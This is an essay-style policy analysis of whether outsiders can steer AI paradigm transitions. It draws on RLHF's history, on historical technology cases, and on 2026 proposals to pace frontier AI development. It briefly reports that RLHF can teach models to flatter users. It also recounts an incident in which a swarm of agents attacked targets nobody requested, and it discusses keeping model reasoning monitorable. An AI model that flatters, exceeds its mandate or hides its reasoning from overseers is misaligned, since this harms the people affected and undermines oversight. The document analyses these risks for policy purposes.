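University researchers have far less compute than frontier developers. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that Stanford's natural-language group had 68 graphics chips for all its work, while Meta planned to have 350,000 by the end of the year. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) and found that most could use between one and eight chips at a time. National facilities help, but the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 chips for researchers across the country to share, while xAI used a cluster of 200,000 for Grok 4.

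The next table gives estimated costs for tests of different sizes, assuming each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Test | Chip time | Cost | Time on 68 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial (10^20 calculations) | 69 hours | $140 | 1 hour |
| Test of how reinforcement learning scales | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | $20,000 to $200,000 | 6 to 61 days |
| Large training run (10^25) | 6.9 million hours | $14 million | 12 years |
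| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models (10^26) | 69 million hours | $140 million | 117 years |

Philanthropists can easily afford the first two. A grant of $36 million would pay for 180 of the most expensive reinforcement-learning tests. But one run of 10^26 calculations would cost more than philanthropists probably gave to AI safety research in 2024. Developing a model also requires many experiments before the final run, and final runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

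Small trials can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little at small scale and much more at large scale. In Davidson's made-up example, a design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 calculations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A university group might drop the design after a $140 trial, whereas a developer that could spend $14 million would discover its value. Similarly, a method that looks safe in a small model may not be safe in a large one.

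Some transitions are easier for outsiders to join than others. Researchers can test new ways of training a reasoning model on a strong pretrained model that someone else has released, as Nvidia did with Meta's Llama. But a new architecture such as recurrent depth usually requires new pretraining. Outsiders therefore had a much better chance of testing alternatives in 2024 than they have in the possible transition to latent reasoning.

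### The safety method that became standard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good test of these arguments, because people concerned about AI safety helped develop it and nearly every major developer adopted it. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind presented it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train AI to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula.

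1. The model makes two attempts at a task.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each attempt a score that predicts such choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the original model to produce attempts with high scores.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with this formula:

Chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

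The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is 1 point ahead, and 88% if A is 2 points ahead. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Outside money helped at the start. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the foundation's head joined OpenAI's board. The grant came to $10 million a year, about a third of the budget of OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI now spends that much in about an hour. But the grant supported OpenAI as a whole, and Google paid for DeepMind's part of the research. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, so investors paid for much of the later work.

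Developers adopted RLHF because it made language models more useful. Raw GPT-3 often continued a user's text when the user wanted an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to fix this in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Their evaluators preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. Some scores on standard tests fell, but the researchers reversed most of these drops by mixing in more pretraining.

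OpenAI made these models the default for its business customers in January 2022 and used the same approach for ChatGPT that November. Anthropic and DeepMind had published their own versions by then.

RLHF doesn't refute Gietelink Oldenziel's argument, because it gave companies a commercial advantage. Like the plastic billiard balls, it was a safety-minded invention that succeeded commercially. Developers might also have found something similar without safety researchers. In 2021 Google researchers were already training models to follow instructions with worked examples, without human comparisons. Safety researchers probably changed how soon developers had a good method and which one they chose.

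Critics argue that RLHF research did more harm than good. It helped turn an awkward research tool into ChatGPT, whose popularity prompted Google's "code red" and attracted huge investment. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), arguing that researchers needed to try the simplest approach before they could study harder problems. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more suddenly. That is plausible, but a delay would also have given safety researchers more time.

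The safety benefit is also mixed. RLHF gives developers a practical way to train models to refuse dangerous requests. But it rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not they are true, so a model can learn to flatter its users. Anyone who offers developers a safer method during a transition faces a similar risk, because a method that makes AI more useful is much easier to promote but also more likely to speed up the race.

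The timing also matters, because the researchers had a working method ready when a new paradigm created a need for it. Christiano and colleagues published RLHF three years before GPT-3, and it became OpenAI's default less than two years after GPT-3 came out.

### Which channels work during a transition

Money and ready-made methods are two of several ways to influence a developer. The table compares the main ones. Its ratings are judgments based on the cases so far.

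| Channel | While a method is new | Once it has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Strong, because they hear of it first and make the early choices | Weaker, because changes cost more |
| Ready-made methods | Strong if they already work and are cheap to add | Strong only if they improve the product |
| Customers | Weak, because they have no good way to compare safety | Stronger if developers use shared tests |
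| Investors | Weak, and they may add to the hurry | Somewhat stronger on known risks |
| Regulators | Weak on design, but able to demand access and reports | Stronger, because they can set specific standards |

Staff probably have the most influence early on. OpenAI employees could object to grading chains of thought before outsiders knew that the company was training reasoning models. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed the July 2026 letter on pacing (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). But their power is informal. Anthropic's employees have special shares that let them vote on only a few matters (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Their influence comes mainly from the company's need for their skills, and many of them also gain financially when the company grows.

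Funders who wait for a transition before looking for safer methods will often be too late. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model 69 days after o1-preview, less time than many foundations take to approve a grant. Funders therefore have to support several candidate methods in advance and accept that most will never be needed.

Customers' money made RLHF a success, but they were paying for helpful answers, which they could judge for themselves. They can't easily judge how well a developer monitors its models, especially while developers still use different tests. They do notice prices, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

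Investors have limited control over Anthropic. According to its filing, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to shareholders. Persuading the trustees could therefore matter more than buying shares, though the trustees choose directors, not training methods. OpenAI may be more exposed to investors' demands, since it expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 and has given investors more time to join its latest funding round. Those investors may want faster growth as much as better safety.

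Outside money can also reach developers through politics. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that a political fund opposed to AI regulation began with more than $100 million but received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Safety advocates can therefore compete financially with the AI industry in politics. But winning an election is only the first step toward changing a law, and a transition can be well advanced by the time the law takes effect.

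A legal threshold that made sense when developers mainly scaled pretraining can also miss important models after developers find better methods. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, even though some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic must still publish a safety framework if it has trained any model above the threshold, but the law's requirement to report on each new frontier model wouldn't cover the models below it.

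Regulators could avoid this by requiring access to developers instead of setting rules for a particular method. Under a voluntary arrangement with Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator with a legal right to see such evidence could examine a new method while it was still secret, without predicting what the method would be.

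## What do earlier technology transitions show?

AI has gone through only a few paradigm transitions, and the latest may have barely begun. Older technologies offer cases with known outcomes. The same questions apply to four of them: the battleship HMS Dreadnought, the light-water nuclear reactor, solar power and recombinant DNA. Did the new technology or method reset the leaders' advantage? Did rivalry intensify? Did anyone deliberately change the direction of development, and did the change last?

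People or governments influenced the direction of all four technologies, but mostly with money or authority that AI safety researchers don't have. Only the biologists steered their own field through voluntary restraint, and they did so before the field had products to sell.

### HMS Dreadnought

Around 1900 a typical battleship carried four heavy guns and many smaller ones. HMS Dreadnought, which the Royal Navy completed in December 1906, carried ten heavy guns, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster than older battleships. Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, had the ship built in about a year, although battleships usually took about three.

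On paper, this cut Britain's lead over foreign navies from 25 first-class battleships to one ship of the new class, according to The National Interest's *Dreadnought*. Germany no longer had to match decades of British shipbuilding. But Britain's lead in the new class soon grew. The table includes battlecruisers, which were faster ships with similar guns and thinner armour. The 1914 figures come from The National Interest's *HMS Dreadnought Made All Other Battleships Obsolete*.

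| Date | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| December 1906 | 1 | 0 |
| October 1909 | 7 | 1 |
| August 1914 | 29 | 17 |

The Dreadnought design made older battleships obsolete but left Britain's shipyards, gun factories and tax revenue intact. Germany started no new battleships for more than a year and a half while it worked out its response. It also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which linked its two coasts, because the new ships were too big for it. Germany finished the work only weeks before the First World War began.

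Historians disagree about whether Fisher made a mistake. 1914-1918-Online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016) notes that contemporaries and later historians criticised him for throwing away Britain's advantage in older battleships. It also gives the best defence, which is that other navies were already planning ships with only big guns, so Fisher put Britain ahead of them. The US Congress had authorised two such ships in March 1905, seven months before work on Dreadnought began, though they didn't enter service until 1910. If the defence is right, Britain would have lost its old advantage within a few years anyway, and Fisher could only choose whether Britain built the new type of ship before its rivals did.

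It is similarly hard to judge whether Dreadnought caused the arms race between Britain and Germany, but it seems to have intensified a race that was already under way. Germany had passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet, and the second planned for 38 battleships. The BBC's *How the Dreadnought sparked the 20th Century's first arms race* quotes an expert who says the launch "set ablaze" the race with Germany, and the pace did increase after 1906. A German law of 1908 raised construction from three large ships a year to four, and in 1909 Britain responded by ordering eight at once. Similarly, OpenAI and Google were already hurrying each other before reasoning models arrived.

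Fisher changed the direction of warship design, and the change lasted until aircraft carriers displaced battleships in the Second World War. It lasted because a navy that kept the old design would have lost to one that adopted the new one. Fisher's success is therefore a poor model for anyone promoting a safer AI method that is slightly less capable.

### Light-water reactors

A nuclear reactor needs something to carry heat away from its fuel, and most designs also need something to slow down the neutrons that keep the reaction going. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. There were several alternatives in the 1950s. Britain and France slowed the neutrons with graphite and carried the heat away with gas, while Canada used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors looked set to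 dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that light-water reactors beat other designs largely because of submarines. The US Navy wanted a reactor that would fit in a submarine and be ready soon. It chose pressurised water, a type of light-water design, for USS Nautilus, which first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy's next nuclear submarine had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which leaked, and the Navy replaced that reactor with a water-cooled one.

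Cold War pressure then led the United States to adapt the naval design for power stations on land. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger nuclear power station in 1956. The American government wanted its own quickly, so it used a design that the Navy's engineers had begun for an aircraft carrier. The resulting power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957. Light-water reactors also suited the United States because they need enriched uranium, which it was already producing in quantity for weapons.

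By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water already had suppliers, trained engineers and years of operating experience. These are the increasing returns in Arthur's model. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse added to this advantage by selling complete power stations at fixed prices. They lost money on the stations, which acted as a private subsidy for the leading design. France, which had spent more than a decade on gas-cooled reactors, switched to light water in 1969.

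Cowan says people consider light-water reactors inferior to their rivals. One concern is safety. A compact core suits a submarine, but in a large power station it can overheat quickly if the cooling fails. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 both involved light-water reactors.

It is hard to know whether a longer contest would have produced a better reactor, because the rival designs never got the same investment. Those that did get a long trial had mixed results. Canada's heavy-water reactors have run for decades. Britain ordered the first of its advanced gas-cooled power stations in 1965 and got no electricity from it until 1983. One of the Soviet Union's graphite reactors exploded at Chernobyl. More variety in the 1950s would have given engineers more evidence, but it wouldn't have guaranteed a safer industry.

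Nuclear power did little to reset existing advantages among American manufacturers, since General Electric and Westinghouse already led in electrical equipment. Intense rivalry between governments shortened the time available to compare reactor designs. The US Navy deliberately chose the pressurised water reactor, but it did so to power submarines. Civilian nuclear power inherited that design, which still dominates reactor construction worldwide, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

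This history suggests that the window, if there is one, can close before most people know it exists. Someone who wanted a different kind of power station would have had to influence the Navy around 1950 or pay for a rival design throughout the 1950s. By 1963, when electricity companies began to order reactors in earnest, light water was years ahead. An AI method can also spread from one use to another. Developers built reasoning models mainly around mathematics and programming, and the same models now run as agents, where the risks are different.

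### Solar power

Solar power is probably the best-known example of people deliberately promoting a cleaner technology. It came up in the online discussion where Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that anyone can steer a paradigm. He argued that solar had made little difference, since it supplied only about 2% of the world's energy, and that subsidies had probably mattered little compared with ordinary technical progress and market incentives. He found nuclear fission, which already worked, or direct measures to cool the planet more promising. Oliver Habryka, another participant, replied that the strategy had worked quite well and that renewables had reached about 40% in the European Union. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that this figure was for European electricity, not world energy.

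The two of them were measuring different things, and the choice matters a great deal.

| Measure | Solar's share |
|---|---|
| World electricity, 2025 | 8.7% |
| World electricity, first half of 2026 | More than 10% |
| World energy supply, 2025 | About 1.7% |
| World energy supply, leaving out the heat that fossil fuels waste | Roughly 4% |

The first figure comes from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) and the second from Sánchez Molina's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026). The third is a calculation. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is about 10 exajoules, out of a world energy supply of just over 600.

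The last row corrects for a bias in energy statistics. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) explains that these statistics count all the energy in coal, oil and gas, although about two thirds of it escapes as heat. For solar, they count only the electricity produced. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the total, or about 516 exajoules. Counting only a third of that lowers the world total to about 256 exajoules and raises solar's share to about 4%.

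Gietelink Oldenziel was right that solar's share of world energy is small, but Habryka was right about where it is heading. Solar generation grew more than tenfold between 2015 and 2025, and Ember calculates that in 2025 it met three quarters of the growth in electricity demand. Electricity from fossil fuels fell by 0.2% that year. But Evans and Nam report that total use of coal, oil and gas still reached record highs, so solar has so far slowed the growth of fossil fuels more than it has replaced them.

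None of this shows whether policy deserves the credit, although governments had long supported solar power. The United States funded solar research after the 1973 oil crisis, Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994, Germany guaranteed solar producers a high price from 2000, and Chinese cities began subsidising the industry in 2007.

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, tried to explain why the cost of making a solar panel fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, after inflation. They wrote an equation that calculates the cost from measurable quantities, such as the panel's efficiency, the silicon it uses and the size of the factory. In the equation, labour, electricity and equipment costs per panel are proportional to factory size to the power of −0.27, so a factory ten times as large spends about 46%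 less on them per panel. They then used data for 1980, 2001 and 2012 to estimate how much of the fall each change explained.

They then grouped the changes by what had probably produced them.

| Cause | Share of the cost reduction, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 59% |
| Larger-scale production | 22% |
| Practice on the factory floor | 7% |
| Other | 12% |

Companies build big factories and pay for research because they expect customers, and Kavlak and colleagues assume that policies such as guaranteed prices create those customers. They therefore credit these policies with the gains from scale and practice, plus half of the gains from research, because they roughly assume that companies did half of it. Together, these gains make up about 60% of the total. In MIT News, Trancik attributed roughly another 30% to public research.

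If private research had achieved nothing, the share for market-building policies would drop to about 29%, and public research would account for the whole 59% attributed to research. Either way, governments account for about 88% of the reduction. That total assumes the market would not have grown without policy. Gietelink Oldenziel would dispute this assumption, and Kavlak and colleagues don't test it. They also estimate that up to 23% of the reduction came from progress outside the solar industry, such as chipmakers' work on silicon.

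Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Ray of Hope?*, come closer to testing what would have happened without subsidies. They identified 78 solar subsidies that Chinese cities introduced from 2007. By 2020, 43 of the country's 358 cities had at least one. They compared each of these cities with a weighted mix of cities that had developed similarly beforehand but never subsidised solar. The subsidies raised solar patenting by 64% on average, and production, exports and the number of companies also rose.

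A city can gain companies by taking them from its neighbours, which would do nothing for the industry as a whole. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues therefore modelled the national industry, allowing for this effect, and ran the model without the subsidies. They estimate that the subsidies account for about half of the 91% fall in solar prices between 2004 and 2019.

The market doesn't account for all of the other half, because this comparison removes only the Chinese cities' subsidies. According to Clean Energy Wire, German support was also attracting Chinese manufacturers. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2023) finds that a subsidy in one country leads companies abroad to innovate more, which lowers prices elsewhere. The exact shares depend on the models, but Gietelink Oldenziel's guess that policy had only a small effect looks wrong.

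In the Chinese model, innovation subsidies gave the best value for money. That is more encouraging than the car-patent study, which detected no effect of research subsidies. However, every city that offered innovation subsidies also offered production subsidies, so the researchers had to rely on their model to separate their effects.

The early leaders in solar did lose their advantage, but to lower prices rather than a new kind of panel. Chinese companies' solar production grew by 76% a year between 2004 and 2013, and by 2019 they accounted for 63% of world production, according to Banares-Sanchez and colleagues. German demand had helped the Chinese companies grow, and they then undercut German manufacturers. This fierce competition mostly helped the public, because companies were racing to make a clean technology cheaper.

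However, ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) argues that the surge in cheap panels undermined promising alternative solar technologies. Governments had steered energy toward solar power, and price competition then narrowed the range of solar technologies.

Solar power also counts against the idea that steering a technology requires a window of opportunity. Governments made progress by funding it for decades, without relying on a single breakthrough. The comparison is still discouraging for AI, because outside funders of AI safety don't have that much money and probably don't have that much time.

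### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that they could cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into a small ring of DNA that bacteria would copy. The method was simple enough for many laboratories to use. It also worried some people because the usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if a strain carrying a virus's cancer genes escaped.

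- **June 1973:** scientists at a conference in New Hampshire hear about the method and vote to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks.
- **July 1974:** Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues publish a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments.
- **February 1975:** about 150 people, mostly scientists, meet at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agree on principles for resuming work.
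- **June 1976:** the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issues detailed rules.

The letter asked for a pause on only two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, the laboratories kept to the pause.

The Asilomar principles matched precautions to the estimated danger. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and biological precautions required researchers to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Suitable bacteria didn't exist, so a team in Alabama spent about a year creating a strain. The principles steered research in the full sense, because they changed how scientists used the method as well as when they used it.

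Several conditions made this possible. In 1974 few laboratories had mastered the method, and most of their leaders knew each other. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, so the people with the most to lose from a pause were asking for one. The request was narrow, the pause lasted about seven months, and other research continued. Many scientists also feared that politicians would impose something stricter if they did nothing.

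Public funding mattered because it turned an informal agreement into rules that the NIH could enforce by withdrawing a university's grants. Scientists also had little reason to cheat in secret, because they wanted credit and could get it only by publishing what they had done. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint breaks down when a company can hide its progress and profit from it later, whereas a biologist in 1974 could hide an experiment but could hardly benefit from it without publishing.

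The prospect of profit strained this arrangement. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, two months before the NIH issued its rules. By 1977 several teams were racing to make bacteria produce insulin. One group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a ring of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. A Harvard group flew to a military laboratory in England because the rules required strict containment for work with human genes. Genentech and its partners, who won the race, built the insulin gene from chemicals, which largely avoided the restrictions.

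The NIH began to relax the strict limits within three years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. This doesn't mean the effort failed, since years of work had produced no sign of the feared harms, and Collingridge advised choosing measures that people could correct later. The rules also created a system of local safety committees that still exists. But if the danger was small from the start, as James Watson and some other scientists came to believe, the pause shows that researchers can hold back but gives little evidence about whether doing so prevents a disaster.

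The pause also covered only people who chose to take part. In the same years the Soviet Union was setting up a large secret programme to develop biological weapons, partly with the new genetic methods, which a meeting of scientists in California could not have stopped.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Did it reset the leaders' advantage? | Did rivalry intensify? | Who changed the direction? | Did the change last? |
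|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Dreadnought | On paper, but Britain soon rebuilt its lead | Yes, though the race had already begun | Fisher, toward more powerful ships | Yes, until aircraft carriers replaced battleships |
| Light-water reactors | Hardly, among American manufacturers | Cold War rivalry cut short the comparison of designs | The US Navy, which was choosing an engine for submarines | Yes, light water still dominates |
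| Solar power | Yes, among panel manufacturers | Yes, mainly over price | Governments, over several decades | Yes, and solar is still growing fast |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Little at first, strongly once insulin was at stake | Researchers, and then their main funder | The oversight did, but most strict limits went within a few years |

The changes that lasted best had stopped requiring much sacrifice from the people who adopted them. Navies wanted ships like Dreadnought, electricity companies found light-water reactors the easiest to buy, and solar panels eventually became cheap. The strict limits on recombinant DNA research kept slowing down the people who followed them, and those limits disappeared. Developers who want to keep AI reasoning readable face the same problem if unreadable methods turn out to perform much better, because readability would then hold them back.

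Acting early mattered most for reactors and recombinant DNA, where a few people made choices that others inherited. But leading companies and countries often kept their advantages through a transition, as Britain did with its shipyards and General Electric with its customers. A frontier developer with the most chips would probably also recover from a change of method, if the new method still needed chips.

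Four famous cases can't establish how often such outcomes occur. People remember Dreadnought because an arms race and a world war followed, and they remember Asilomar because the scientists agreed. A change of method that caused no race, or a call for restraint that everyone ignored, is much less likely to appear in a history book. The cases also differ in what counts as a transition, since solar power developed gradually and Dreadnought arrived in a single day.

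None of the earlier transitions combined private money and speed as AI does. Governments paid for the battleships and the first reactors, and public grants supported most of the early work on recombinant DNA. Private companies competed hard in solar, but over decades. Germany put its first dreadnought into service almost three years after Britain did, while DeepSeek released a reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI did.

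Even the biologists, who moved quickly and largely agreed with each other, took 23 months to go from Berg's letter to the NIH rules. If AI researchers had started the same process the day OpenAI released o1-preview, their rules would have been ready in August 2026, about three weeks before Astra's release.

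## Can rivals agree on limits while methods are changing?

AI developers began to discuss common limits in the summer of 2026, as AI took over more of AI research. By December, six companies had promised the White House that they would audit their safety controls, but they had not agreed to slow down or to avoid any particular method. The firmest limits on speed were those Anthropic had set for itself.

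If developers hurry through a transition because each fears the others, a limit that binds all of them could give them time to compare versions of a new method and give outsiders time to influence which one they choose.

The new method is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes three stages. In the first, people design the experiments and AI helps. In the second, where Parekh places the industry now, AI does most of the work while people supervise. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor without human involvement. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This transition is unusual because it changes who does the research more than what a model is. It still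 changes how developers improve their models, and they have not settled how to manage it.

### From a letter to a plan for legislation

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers moved first, publishing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as SmarterX reports. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Amodei, Pachocki, Sutskever and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

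The signatories wanted the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter on the same terms. Its statement, in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future". A company could therefore support the letter without changing its plans. A more demanding letter, dated 4 September, appeared on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Its signatories called on developers to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework with third-party verification.

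On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its next generation. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

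The essay proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

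Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Parekh writes that Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported Amodei within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington then called the whole thing a hoax.

The government gave its answer on 29 September, when President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI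 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". These terms probably made it easier for Nvidia to sign, less than three weeks after Huang had rejected pacing.

Amodei published a more detailed plan on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlines a law based on five principles. By Parekh's account, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

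- Developers would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
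- Above certain levels of capability, developers could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had kept up.

The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and regulators could extend it, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how intelligent it becomes relative to people, as 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) reported.

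### How much time would a wait buy?

Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait than the one Amodei wants the law to require. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though researchers can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei argues that even 14 days prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

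The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI might go through six more generations after self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

Even that could overstate the delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

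In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay kept growing at the same rate as it did between Gould and Bostock's two results, a developer would have to wait about six months after each model to gain one year. That extrapolation goes well beyond the waits they reported, and their results depend on one scenario.

A fixed wait would become more restrictive if new models arrived faster. Under a 14-day rule, a developer would go without its best model about 8% of the time if it trained a new frontier model every six months, and half the time if it trained one every four weeks. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing runaway acceleration than to creating time for safety research at the current pace.

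### Limits on speed and limits on method

The proposed wait limits how fast developers can move, while a ban on latent reasoning would limit which methods they can use. Both need definitions that developers can't easily exploit.

To require a wait, regulators would first have to decide when a model is "significantly more capable". In November Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a rule based on it could have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because that progress came after pretraining. Regulators would also have to cover unfinished versions of a model. Otherwise, a developer could use one for research before training officially ended. They would also have to separate capability research from safety research, although a better way to grade a model's answers may serve both.

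To check compliance, somebody would have to see which models a developer was using, and for what, throughout the waiting period. Embedded evaluators could inspect records of this use, but rivals couldn't.

A ban on "latent reasoning" would be vague because researchers don't agree on what the term covers. A limit on opaque serial depth, or how much sequential computation a model can do between readable steps, would be more precise. An evaluator could calculate this depth from the model's design and then check that the developer had built the model as described. The measure has flaws, but such a limit would be easier to define and verify than a limit on speed.

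It would also go out of date more easily. A limit on depth would not restrict AI that writes the training code for its successor, for example. During a transition, regulators may not know which feature of a new method to restrict, and a speed limit gives them time to find out.

Limits on method may also be harder to negotiate. A speed limit applies to every leading developer, while a ban on recurrent depth would mainly affect developers that had already adopted it, reportedly including OpenAI. They would have to redesign their models while their rivals carried on as before.

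According to 爱范儿, Anthropic now evaluates major algorithmic innovations for their effects on alignment and monitorability before it uses them to train models. The policy forbids no design in advance, and the evaluation happens while an idea is still fairly easy to abandon. Of the measures adopted in 2026, this comes closest to using a change of method as a chance to steer research. But Anthropic itself decides which innovations count as major and how much monitorability it will give up. An industry-wide version would need shared tests, and developers still measure monitorability in different ways.

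### Would limits protect the leaders?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules that will keep competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of Amodei for a similar reason but draws a different conclusion. Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous and favours regulation, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

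Some details of Amodei's plan count against the charge of regulatory capture. He wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company seeking protection would be more likely to ask for a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded compliant companies from liability.

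The wait could also give companies that trail the leader a chance to catch up, because they could keep using their best models if those models didn't advance the frontier. The objection applies more strongly to mandatory tests and audits, because a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to pay for them out of a smaller budget.

### The antitrust problem

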